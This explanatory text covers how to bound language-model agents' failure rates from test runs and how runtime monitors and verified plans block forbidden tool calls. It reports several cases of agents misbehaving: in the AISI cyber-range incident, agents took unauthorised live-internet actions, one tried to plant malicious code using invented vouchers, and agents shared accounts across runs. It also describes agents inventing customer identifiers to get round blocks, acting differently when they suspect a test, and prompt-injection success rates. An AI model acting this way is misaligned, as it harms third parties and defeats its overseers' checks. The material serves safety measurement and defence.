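Ebtekar and Cohen detect unfamiliar situations without a measure of distance. Their agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −*L* is possible. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. If it gives probability *q* to receiving −*L* from now on, its expected reward is at most

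(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × (−*L*) = 1 − (*L* + 1)*q*.

Whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or lower, it hands control to a mentor. With *L* = 999, a 0.2% suspicion is enough.

They prove that if *L* is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short computer program can recognise unless a mentor has caused it first. The required *L* doubles with each additional bit in the shortest such program, so an event that takes 20 more bits needs an *L* about a million times larger. A program that recognises that a database no longer exists is probably short, but one that recognises that a customer's trust is gone probably isn't. The designer doesn't have to write the program or foresee the event.

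The agent also learns by letting a mentor take over at random, less and less often. The proof that it will match its best mentor assumes that a mentor takes over with probability *t*^(−1/3) at step *t*, for increasingly long turns. If the agent discounts future rewards at 0.99 per step, a mentor is in control about 70% of the time around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. Other schedules may do better, but the published guarantee covers this one.

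The agent considers every possible computable environment, so no computer can run it exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They acknowledge that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it can't reach a result that requires doing something its mentors never would. It might also build a successor without the restriction, and a mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

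## Estimating a language-model agent's failure rate from test runs

Few operators of a language-model agent have a world model from which they could compute its failure rate, and the agent's written instructions don't determine what it will do. Developers therefore run the agent on test tasks, count the failures and use the count to calculate a confidence bound on the failure rate.

### What a clean record can show

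A test can miss a rare failure just as a log can, so if an agent fails each run independently with an unknown probability *p*, all *n* runs succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit *U* is the largest failure rate at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time, so

(1 − *U*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

With no failures in *n* runs, the 95% upper limit *U* on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, where 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded up. A limit of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs, and a limit of 1 in a million takes about three million. If some runs fail, *U* is the largest failure rate that would produce that few failures at least 5% of the time. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, one failure raises the number of runs needed to 4,742, and two raise it to about 6,300.

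These limits are weaker than they look. An agent whose failure rate is exactly 3/*n* has a 5% chance of passing all *n* test runs, and it will fail three times on average in the next *n* jobs. An operator who wants 95% confidence that a series of jobs has at least a 95% chance of finishing without a failure needs about 58 failure-free test runs for every job in the series.

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued on these grounds that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates required of software in passenger aircraft and similar systems. Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) cites Littlewood and Strigini for this arithmetic.

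Developers can test software agents faster by running many copies at once. If a test job takes ten minutes, 1,000 machines can run three million jobs in about three weeks. A large developer could therefore test for a failure rate limit of 1 in a million on short jobs, but testing for a limit of 1 in a billion would take the same machines 57 years. Finding three million test jobs that resemble the real ones, and judging every result correctly, is much harder than running them.

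### A test in which some runs failed

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported failures in its test runs. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

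The observed failure rate, written *p̂*, is 10/122, or 8.2%. The simplest 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small counts, and if no run fails it shrinks to a single point at zero. The Wilson interval instead includes every *p* for which the observed result lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

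For 10 failures in 122 runs, this gives a range of 4.5% to 14.4%. The upper limit alone, as in the calculation for clean runs, is 13.5%.

These figures combine seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine failing runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 11.4% to 35.2% |
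| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8.0% |

The overall failure rate of 8.2% mostly reflects how often AISI happened to run each model. If it had run only Mythos 5, the observed rate would have been more than twice as high.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI (2026) reports that the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden "flag". The instructions named the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but not what they could do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs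 with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't fully explain the failures.

The software developer Willison (2026) found it unsurprising that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The interval therefore applies only to these models on these tasks with the filters off, and only if the runs were independent.

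### Harm that takes several steps

Serious harm may take several steps. To destroy a customer's data permanently, for example, an agent might have to find the backups, get permission to delete them, delete them and then delete the original. An agent that fails can often try again, but few test runs get through the whole sequence. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues therefore divided dangerous tasks into ordered steps, prepared a starting point for each step and ran the agent a few times from each. On one four-step task, two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at every step.

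Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many attempts in real use such a record can cover. They require 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within *B* attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. The number of attempts covered depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

The first part of the calculation is the same in every case. If the agent succeeds at the four steps with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₄, all forty test runs fail with probability

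[(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)]¹⁰.

The tester can rule out any combination for which this is below 2.5%. Among the remaining combinations, the product *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄ is largest when all four probabilities are equal. Each is then 1 − 40^(−1/40), or 8.8%, and the product is about 0.006%.

Now suppose every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. It completes the task only if it succeeds four times in a row. The last of these successes can fall on any of the *B* − 3 attempts from the fourth to the *B*th, each with a probability of at most 0.006%. The chance of completion is therefore at most (*B* − 3) × 0.006%, which stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. This bound slightly overstates the risk, because an agent that fails at a later step has used up several attempts. An exhaustive computer search that takes this into account extends the budget to 185.

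If the agent instead keeps every step it has completed, it needs only four successes anywhere in its budget of attempts. At a success rate of 8.8% per attempt, the chance of this is 0.8% within ten attempts and 1.2% within eleven, so the same record covers only ten attempts. An agent with these success rates would finish within 169 attempts with a probability above 99.9%.

Many real tasks lie in between, because some steps save progress and others don't. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the steps between two such checkpoints a segment. For small risks, the number of failed test runs needed is approximately

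*N* ≈ ln(1/α) × (*B*ᵃ ÷ (*a*! · ε))^(1/*K*),

where ε is the permitted chance of completion and 1 − α is the confidence. Only segments that the agent is unlikely to complete within the budget count, and *a* is the number of these segments and *K* the number of steps in them. For a budget of a million attempts and a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, a four-step task needs about 1,200 failed runs if failures erase everything, and about 16 million if they erase nothing.

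The tester should divide the runs equally among the steps that matter and use almost none on the others. Suppose the agent needs three successes in a row, then reaches a checkpoint, then needs one more success. If its budget is so large that it is nearly certain to pass the last step eventually, testing that step adds almost nothing. Steps that always succeed, such as a scripted login, can also reduce the number of runs needed, because an agent that has to start over uses attempts on them too. In one six-step example with a budget of 100 attempts, three of these steps reduce the number of runs needed from 78 to 63.

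The tester has to fix the number of runs and the rule for passing before seeing any results. If even one run fails, the tester can't use the rule for records with no failures to certify anything.

### The assumption behind the step-by-step bound

The calculation also relies on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. In real use, the agent's chance of success at each step must be no higher than it was from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. There must also be no other route to the goal and no way to skip a step. The test runs don't check any of these conditions.

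The assumption can fail because an agent that reaches the third step on its own has notes and files that the prepared starting point lacks, or because it learns from its failures. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also give an example with a hidden shared cause. In the database case, suppose the agent finds a leaked administrator password in 8.8% of campaigns. It succeeds at every step with the password and always fails without it. If each test run starts fresh, each succeeds 8.8% of the time, and forty failures in a row have a probability of 2.5%, so forty failures can't rule this agent out. Yet the agent completes all four steps in only four attempts with probability 8.8%, whereas multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.006%.

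A 2020 result by Bishop and Povyakalo, cited in the 2026 paper, generalizes this point. If a system fails only when all its parts fail, and those failures may depend on each other in any way, testing the parts separately shows no more than testing the whole system. The same is true of a harm that requires success at every step. In the password example, the record at 40 runs gives an upper bound of 8.8% on the risk, the same bound that 40 clean runs of the complete task would give.

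The step-by-step method replaces a very large number of runs with an assumption about how the steps are related, and that assumption needs support from other evidence. The method therefore doesn't refute the 1993 argument.

### Runs that are not independent

Some progress survived from one of AISI's runs to the next, even though each run took place in a virtual machine. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. In the step-by-step calculation, this kind of carryover can reduce the number of attempts covered from 169 to 10.

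The Wilson interval for the 122 runs is also probably too narrow. The formula assumes the runs are independent, but some of the ten failures may have happened partly because of an earlier failure.

Runs can also be related because they share a task. In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) built 328 test cases from 76 office tasks by adding malicious instructions to files, web pages, tools or other material. They ran each case with 20 combinations of a language model and a *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Of the 6,560 runs, 4,461 (68%) were unsafe. Because cases built from the same task tend to have similar results, the researchers estimated the uncertainty in their results by repeatedly drawing 76 tasks at random, with replacement, and keeping all the runs of each task drawn.

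Dependence between runs can greatly affect the upper limit on the failure rate when no run fails. If 328 runs without a failure are independent, the limit is 0.9%. If cases from the same task always had the same result, the 328 runs would be equivalent to 76 independent runs, and the limit would be 3.9%. The correct limit is usually between these two values, and the tester has to estimate it from the data.

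Zhou and colleagues ran each case only once per combination, so their intervals don't include the variation between repeated runs of one case. If a tester instead runs a single task 2,995 times without a failure, the result shows that the agent rarely fails at that task, but it provides hardly any evidence about other tasks.

### Settings that hide rare failures

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the developer chooses how the program picks one. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most likely token. Other settings draw a token at random, often after lowering a number called the temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, or after discarding the least likely tokens.

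Greedy decoding produces the same run every time if the agent's environment also responds identically. A thousand repetitions then give no more information than one, and an action to which the model gives a 1% probability may never occur in the test. Low temperatures also make unlikely actions rarer. Suppose that, once per run, the model chooses between a safe command and a destructive one, with probabilities of 99% and 1% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.6, the probability of the destructive command falls to 0.047%. The agent then has an 87% chance of completing 299 test runs without choosing it, compared with 5% at a temperature of 1. If the customer later runs the agent at a temperature of 1, the result from the lower temperature is not a valid estimate of its failure rate.

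*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching an agent's possible runs instead of sampling a few. The program, BOA, builds a tree of the agent's possible outputs and its tools' replies, drops branches whose probability falls below a chosen limit, and explores more deeply where a judge detects signs of danger. The resulting safety score is the safe runs' share of the total probability of all sufficiently likely runs.

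One study tested four open models from 2024 on 72 tasks. On the tasks that all four passed under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an average score of 0.88. Even there, the search found that a noticeable share of the likely runs were unsafe, although the usual greedy-decoding test had recorded no failures. The search took two to six minutes per task on average.

BOA is better at finding failures than at measuring how often they happen. A score of 0.88 doesn't mean that the agent will fail 12% of the time in use, because the search favours dangerous branches, had at most ten minutes per task, and ignored everything below the probability limit. The score also depends on the judge being right, and the method needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't obtain. When the possible harm is catastrophic, finding one unsafe run is useful in itself because it shows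 that such a run is possible.

### Counting the failures correctly

Estimating the failure rate requires a way to judge whether each run failed, and task completion is a poor guide. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, 97% of the unsafe runs still completed the user's task. They therefore listed signs of unsafe behaviour for each case in advance, such as a message to an outside address, and used a program to check for them. This method is consistent, but it misses any harm that nobody listed.

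Many developers use a second language model to judge whether each run failed. The effect of this judge's errors depends on how rare real failures are. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of runs, and the judge detects 90% of the failures but also flags 1% of the harmless runs. It then flags about 1.1% of all runs, and about 92% of those are false alarms. People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged runs.

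Missed failures are a more serious problem. If the judge misses a random 20% of failures, 2,995 runs without a flag no longer support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the tester needs 3,744. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of runs is enough. People would have to read unflagged runs to check for such failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 unflagged runs contain a failure, they would have to read 2,995 and find none. Automated judging therefore still requires human work when the required failure rate is low.

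Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of the safety rules. Four small commercial models judged the same records of agents' behaviour under reworded rules that three human annotators confirmed had the same meaning. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the number that changed when the same prompt was repeated. Between 18% and 43% of all observed changes were on clear cases under rules with the same meaning. In a test with 122 runs, a 9% rate would alter about eleven verdicts, more than the ten failures that AISI found. AISI combined automated scanning with manual expert analysis, which makes such errors less likely in its count.

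When the researchers reworded the rules, a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, made no extra changes to its verdicts, although 31% of the changes it did make were unreasonable by their definition. When they replaced strict rules with lenient ones, the four small models changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. So a failure rate is meaningful only together with the exact rules that define a failure.

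### One model in several roles

Developers often give an agent several layers of protection and may use the same language model in more than one of them. How this affects the risk depends on whether every layer has to work or one is enough.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers that must all hold. The first checks whether a plan follows the user's instructions and the rules, the second whether the agent is approved for its surroundings, and the third whether each action is safe as the agent carries it out. By Boole's inequality, if each layer holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%. If the layers always fail together, as they might when they share a model, all three hold with probability 99%, so the bound is too low.

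A backup is less effective when its errors are correlated with the agent's. Suppose the agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of runs, and a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions. If the two errors are independent, harm happens in 0.01% of runs. If the agent and monitor use the same model and share a blind spot, the monitor may miss the same actions the agent gets wrong, and harm could happen in up to 1% of runs.

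Independence also reduces how much testing the operator needs. If the failures are independent, 150 clean tests of the agent and 150 of the monitor on harmful actions are enough to show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is at most 0.01%, by the same calculation as for the four steps. Without independence, the operator has to test the two together, which takes 29,956 clean runs. Using a different model for the monitor helps, but Bensalem and colleagues warn that leading models share much of their training data, so some correlation remains.

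### From the test to real use

An agent may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. If it behaves well only then, the runs in which it suspects a test provide no evidence about real use. Suppose an agent passes 2,995 runs but mistakes only 299 of them for real jobs. The upper limit on its failure rate in real jobs is then 1%, not the 0.1% the tester would report, and the tester probably doesn't know which 299 runs those were.

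Test runs can also overestimate the failure rate, because an agent that believes it is in an exercise may do things it would avoid in reality. In another test described by OpenAI, its models had to attack an invented target and had been told that they had no internet access. The test environment was connected by mistake, and the target's name happened to match a real domain, so a model broke into a real website. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that in AISI's test, Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, and calls the evidence so far mixed.

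Even an agent that can't recognise a test may face different jobs in use than in testing. Suppose the database agent loses data in 1% of jobs on nearly full disks and never on other disks. If one test job in twenty has a nearly full disk, the measured rate will be about 0.05%, but a customer whose disks are all nearly full faces a rate of 1%. The operator can reduce this problem by testing each kind of job separately. If the agent loses no data in 368 runs on nearly full disks and 368 on other disks, the failure rate is at most 1% for any mixture of the two, with 95% confidence. This works only for differences that the operator has thought of.

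In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the share of unsafe runs depended heavily on how a malicious instruction reached the agent. When the attacker hid the instruction inside apparently normal material, the unsafe share was 98.7% if the instruction came through an add-on "skill" and 46.5% if it came through an external tool. (These shares leave out safe runs in which nothing showed that the agent had met the instruction or defended itself against it.) The unsafe share also varied with the harness, ranging from 58% to 64% across all attacks for one model, Qwen3.7-Plus. A rate measured with one set of tools therefore can't be applied to another without further testing.

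Bensalem and colleagues point out that when a developer updates or replaces the model behind an agent, all the probabilities must be estimated again from new runs. An operator who needs an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate and receives a new model every month has to find 2,995 suitable runs every month. To use the old runs as evidence about the new model, the operator would have to argue that the update hasn't made the agent worse, which is usually what the test was meant to establish.

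### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

To get an upper limit below 3/*n* from *n* runs, a tester has to assume something about how rare failures arise. One method, *multilevel splitting*, estimates the probability of a rare event as the product of the probabilities of its stages. Suppose a harm takes four stages and the agent completes each stage in 10% of the runs that reach it, so the harm happens in 0.01% of runs. With 100 runs at each stage, the tester sees about ten successes per stage, and the typical error of the product is about 60%. Estimating the rate that accurately from complete runs would take about 28,000 runs instead of 400.

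In the standard method, each stage starts from states that earlier runs reached. Phuong and colleagues' method starts from prepared states instead, which takes fewer resources but needs the transport assumption. The available evidence suggests caution about its accuracy. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates built from steps can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. In a safety claim, that error could make the agent look safer than it is.

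Importance sampling, which deliberately draws rare failures more often, can also put the rate far too low.

A third method extrapolates from the worst cases. The tester calculates each prompt's probability of failure from the model's token probabilities and observes how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 10 prompts leads to failure once in 100 million runs, the worst of 100 once in a million, and the worst of 1,000 once in 10,000. If the trend continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will lead to failure about once in 100 runs. The tester can check this forecast by running 9,000 more prompts. The tester can't check a forecast for ten million prompts until the agent has handled that many, and by then customers have already borne the risk. The trend also doesn't cover kinds of prompts that never appeared in the test, such as an error message from a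 new storage system.

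## Blocking forbidden actions while a language-model agent runs

Test runs estimate how often an agent breaks a rule, but the estimate may no longer hold once the model changes. For some rules, the operator can instead block violations while the agent runs. A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs to do something, such as copy a file or delete a database. A *monitor* is a program that receives every call first and refuses those that would break a rule, so the rule holds whatever calls the model makes. It does the job of a logical shield in reinforcement learning, but it checks a record of the agent's calls, which avoids having to model every state of the servers.

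### From a sentence to a blocked call

Suppose the database agent has separate tools for copying a database, verifying the copy and deleting the original, and the operator adopts the rule "never delete the old copy before verification". He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such rules as logical formulas about the record of calls. In their notation, this one becomes

∀*c*: Delete. ∃*c′*: Verify. *c′* ≺ *c* ∧ *c′*.database = *c*.database ∧ *c′*.result = true.

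In words, for every call *c* to the delete tool, an earlier call *c′* to the verify tool checked the same database and returned "true". The formula excludes verifications that find damage and verifications of another customer's database, which the sentence left open.

The agent copies the database and then tries to delete the original. The monitor adds the requested call to a trial version of the record and evaluates the formula. The record contains no verification, so the monitor blocks the call and returns a message stating what is missing. The agent runs the verification, which finds damage and returns "false". If the agent tries the deletion again, the monitor blocks it again. The monitor allows the deletion only after the agent makes a second copy and a verification returns "true".

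The guarantee follows by induction. The record starts empty and breaks no rule. The monitor lets a call run only if the record would still meet every rule with that call added. The record therefore meets every rule after each call, however many calls the agent makes. The proof holds however the model chooses its requests, so it covers a confused model, a model that follows an attacker's instructions and a later version of the model. This is an all-outcomes guarantee that counts the model's requests among the outcomes. It covers avoiding harm but does not ensure that the agent finishes its task.

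A monitor can enforce a rule this way only if refusing a call is always enough to keep the rule. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) cites Schneider's 2000 work on monitors for ordinary programs, which enforce safety properties, or rules that something must never happen. "Close every public link that you open" is not a safety property. Opening a link doesn't break the rule, because the agent can still close it later, and if the agent crashes first, the monitor has had no call to refuse. The operator can replace this rule with a stricter one that forbids public links. Rules about a call's own result are also hard to enforce, because the result is available only after the call has run, which is too late if the call is irreversible.

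### What a refusal does to the task

Blocking a forbidden action prevents the violation but leaves the task unfinished. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a test with simulated airline and shop customers. In that test, blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both correctly and safely in most settings. The agents looked for ways around the blocks, for example by inventing customer identifiers to pass an identity check.

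That test comes from *The Verifier Tax* (2026), which reports that agents recovered after only about 5% to 21% of refusals. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, recovered after 8 of 25 refusals (32%) in the airline tasks and none of three in the shop tasks. With only three cases, the 95% upper limit on the true recovery rate in the shop tasks is 63%. The study suggests that a monitor should tell the agent how to continue as well as what it may not do.

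Blocking can also help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes small Python checks on a tool call's arguments and the current state of the database. They raised task success as well as safety in cases where the blocked call would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish. Agent-C, another system in the review by Dantas and colleagues, restricts the model while it writes a call, so that it can only produce calls that obey the rules. It raised the share of GPT-5 runs that obeyed the rules from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%. These results come from different tasks and rules, and the reviewers gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so the results don't support predicting a particular gain or loss elsewhere.

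Designers can choose how strict a check should be when the evidence about a call is unclear. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) evaluates a check on computer commands by the share of commands that are both correct and admitted, and by the share of admitted commands that silently miss their target. The designer sets a minimum level of safety, then picks the setting that admits the most correct commands. Some wrong refusals are acceptable because the agent can recover from a refusal but not from an irreversible error.

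### Plans verified before the agent starts

SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, combines a monitor with a plan that a proof program checks before the agent makes any call. A language model drafts the rules and a *contract* for every tool once per field of work, and people correct the drafts. A contract states what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. The contract for the verify tool might require that the copy exists and guarantee a true-or-false answer. Preparing the rules took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks.

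For each job, the language model writes a plan as a state diagram. Each arrow stands for at most one tool call, and conditions on earlier results determine which arrow the agent may take. For example, a plan could have the agent copy the database, verify the copy, and delete the original if the check returns "true". Otherwise, the agent could copy and verify once more before calling the engineer.

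Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, then checks that, for every result the contracts allow, every call meets its tool's precondition, the agent never reaches an unfinished state with no open arrow, and every complete path obeys every rule. If the plan omitted the condition on the verification result, the agent could delete the original after a "false". Dafny would reject the plan, and the language model would receive the failed check and try to repair the plan, with up to eight retries.

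A plan in this format may not contain loops. It can let the agent try a copy up to twice and then call the engineer, but it can't let the agent keep trying until the copy works. Every path therefore ends, though it may end in a state that means "cannot proceed safely". Dafny proves that an agent following the plan breaks no rule. It doesn't prove that the agent finishes the job, so a plan that gave up immediately would pass the same checks.

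The language model may also depart from the plan, and some plans still fail a check after the last retry. The monitor therefore checks each call as the agent runs. When it blocks a call, the agent can see from the plan which steps remain. For high-stakes work, SOTERIA has a stricter mode that accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls in the plan.

He and colleagues tested four language models on 50 airline tasks and 114 shop tasks, in which a language model also plays the customer. They also used 43 longer tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark that includes work with files and documents. For comparison, they ran the models without protection and with three other systems, including AgentSpec, which checks each call against rules but has no plan. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

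| Tasks | Protection | Completed | Completed without a violation | All tasks without a violation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | none | 64.0% | 52.0% | 82.0% | $0.32 |
| Airline | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | 86.0% | $0.34 |
| Airline | SOTERIA | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% | $0.80 |
| Shop | none | 53.5% | 46.5% | 87.7% | $0.37 |
| Shop | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | 88.6% | $0.38 |
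| Shop | SOTERIA | 90.4% | 90.4% | 100% | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon | none | 30.2% | 11.6% | 55.8% | $0.97 |
| Toolathlon | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | 46.5% | $0.93 |
| Toolathlon | SOTERIA | 18.6% | 18.6% | 100% | $0.43 |

The induction implies the 100% figure. He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that their monitor enforces, so the figure confirms that the monitor works as designed but not that the rules express the airline's policy. The violations under AgentSpec are more surprising, because all 24 airline rules concern what must be true before a call, which a monitor can check. The researchers had translated their rules into AgentSpec's format, probably without capturing all of them.

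The completion figures are better evidence, since completion is determined by the benchmarks' own tests. Part of the gain comes from guidance rather than blocking. Without protection, Opus made the required change in only 57% of the shop tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human. With a plan, it always made the change. But on Toolathlon, Opus completed fewer tasks with SOTERIA than without it, and so did the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (9.3% with SOTERIA, 16.3% without). Both still completed more tasks without a violation when using SOTERIA.

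To separate the effects, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks with another model, GPT-5.4-mini. With unchecked plans, the model completed 44% of tasks without a violation and broke rules 13 times in total. Verifying the plans and building them from verified parts raised the success rate to 50% but left 12 violations, so verified plans alone did not keep the model within the rules. Adding the monitor raised the success rate to 60% and removed every violation.

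This comparison didn't include SOTERIA's monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan adds to a good monitor. In a repeat with five runs and only three planning retries, GPT-5.4-mini completed 50.8% of the airline tasks without a violation under SOTERIA and 48.0% under AgentSpec, with overlapping 95% intervals. For this model, SOTERIA may therefore improve task success only slightly over a plain monitor. The difference in violations was clearer, with none under SOTERIA and about four per run under AgentSpec.

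### When a condition is itself uncertain

The verification bug described earlier sometimes makes the verify tool return "true" for a damaged copy. The monitor then allows the deletion, because the rule as written is satisfied. Many useful rules also depend on checks that can be wrong. For example, enforcing "send no personal data to outsiders" requires a program that recognises personal data, and that program makes mistakes.

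A simple monitor turns each uncertain condition into a yes or a no, which can hide a risk. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to send material from two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a 45% probability that one message is confidential and a 25% probability that the other is. With a 50% threshold, the monitor treats both as not confidential. But the probability that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not.

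Their alternative carries the probabilities through the whole run and calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with them. In their main example, an agent runs a redaction tool on file A, joins the result to file B and sends everything to a supplier. File A is confidential with probability 90% and file B with probability 20%, and redaction fails with probability 10%. Confidential data leaves the company if A is confidential and the redaction fails, or if B is confidential.

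If the three events are independent, the first route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

Without assuming independence, the monitor has to use the highest probability that any dependence between the events allows. The first route can't be more likely than its less likely part, so its probability is at most 0.1. The probability of at least one route is highest when the two never happen together, which gives 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks at 0.3 or above would therefore stop the message, but would let it through if it assumed independence.

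The independence assumption causes larger errors when an agent repeats a check, because the second pass misses the same things as the first. Two passes of the redaction tool over the same file can leave the risk at 10%, when assuming independence would give 1%. The same problem arises if the database agent verifies a copy twice with the same faulty tool.

Computing the exact worst case means solving a linear program with one unknown for every combination of facts being true or false. With 40 facts, there are already too many unknowns to handle before each tool call. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead keep only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, at most 861 numbers for 40 facts. They then search for the values that make a violation most likely, subject to constraints that every real distribution meets. Because the search includes every real distribution, its result is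 never below the true worst case, though it may be above it because some values that meet the constraints match no real distribution. If the result is under the limit, the true risk is too.

The researchers tested how tight the bound is on 197 recorded command-line runs and 377 recorded runs of other agents, leaving out those too complex for the exact calculation. With a limit of 20%, their method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit, and no others. On the command-line runs, a method that assumed independence missed 40% of these actions, and simple yes-or-no thresholds missed 28%. The new method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. Assuming independence can also block too much. When the researchers specified that all the input files tended to be confidential together, 39% of the independence method's blocks were unjustified, compared with 2% of the new method's.

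These figures measure how well the method calculates a bound, not how often agents leak data, because the researchers generated the input probabilities at random. "Utility" in their results means the share of blocks that were justified. They didn't measure how many tasks an agent completes under such a monitor.

The bound also depends on the accuracy of its inputs. An operator can test the redaction tool and calculate a confidence bound on its failure rate, as for an agent. But if three inputs each have a 95% confidence bound, the operator can be only 85% confident that all three bounds hold. The method also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often, which is doubtful when the attacker writes the text that a classifier reads.

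The worst-case estimate can become useless on long runs. If an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being confidential, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. The monitor would then block everything unless the operator knows something about how the files are related.

ProbGuard, which Dantas and colleagues review, avoids this by using recorded runs to learn a Markov chain, a model of how likely each next state is. It reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in one study of household agents. A learned chain can predict unsafe behaviour several steps ahead, but the accuracy of its warnings depends on how well the recorded runs match the agent's present behaviour.

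### What the guarantee covers

*What Can Be Enforced?* certifies a monitor only under fixed conditions or stated assumptions about probabilities, and describes this guarantee as "not universal semantic safety". For a monitor like the database agent's, the proof covers the rules as written, the tools as their contracts describe them, and effects that pass through the checked interface.

The rules as written may differ from the rules people meant. The airline policy in SOTERIA's tests grants $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The published formula requires the amount to be $100 or $50 but doesn't connect it to the reason, so an agent that pays $100 for a delay satisfies the formula but breaks the policy. He et al. had people review every clause from the start, and report that they still corrected mistranslated rules and added missing ones while checking their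 results.

Automatic translation without such a review is much less reliable. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote planning problems in PDDL that were formally valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. A model with additional training got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a proof about a mistranslated rule still gives false confidence.

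A contract can be wrong in the same way. If the contract for a delete tool mentions the database but not the backups stored on the same volume, no rule about backups will stop the call. SOTERIA halts the run when a tool's result contradicts its contract, but only after the tool has acted.

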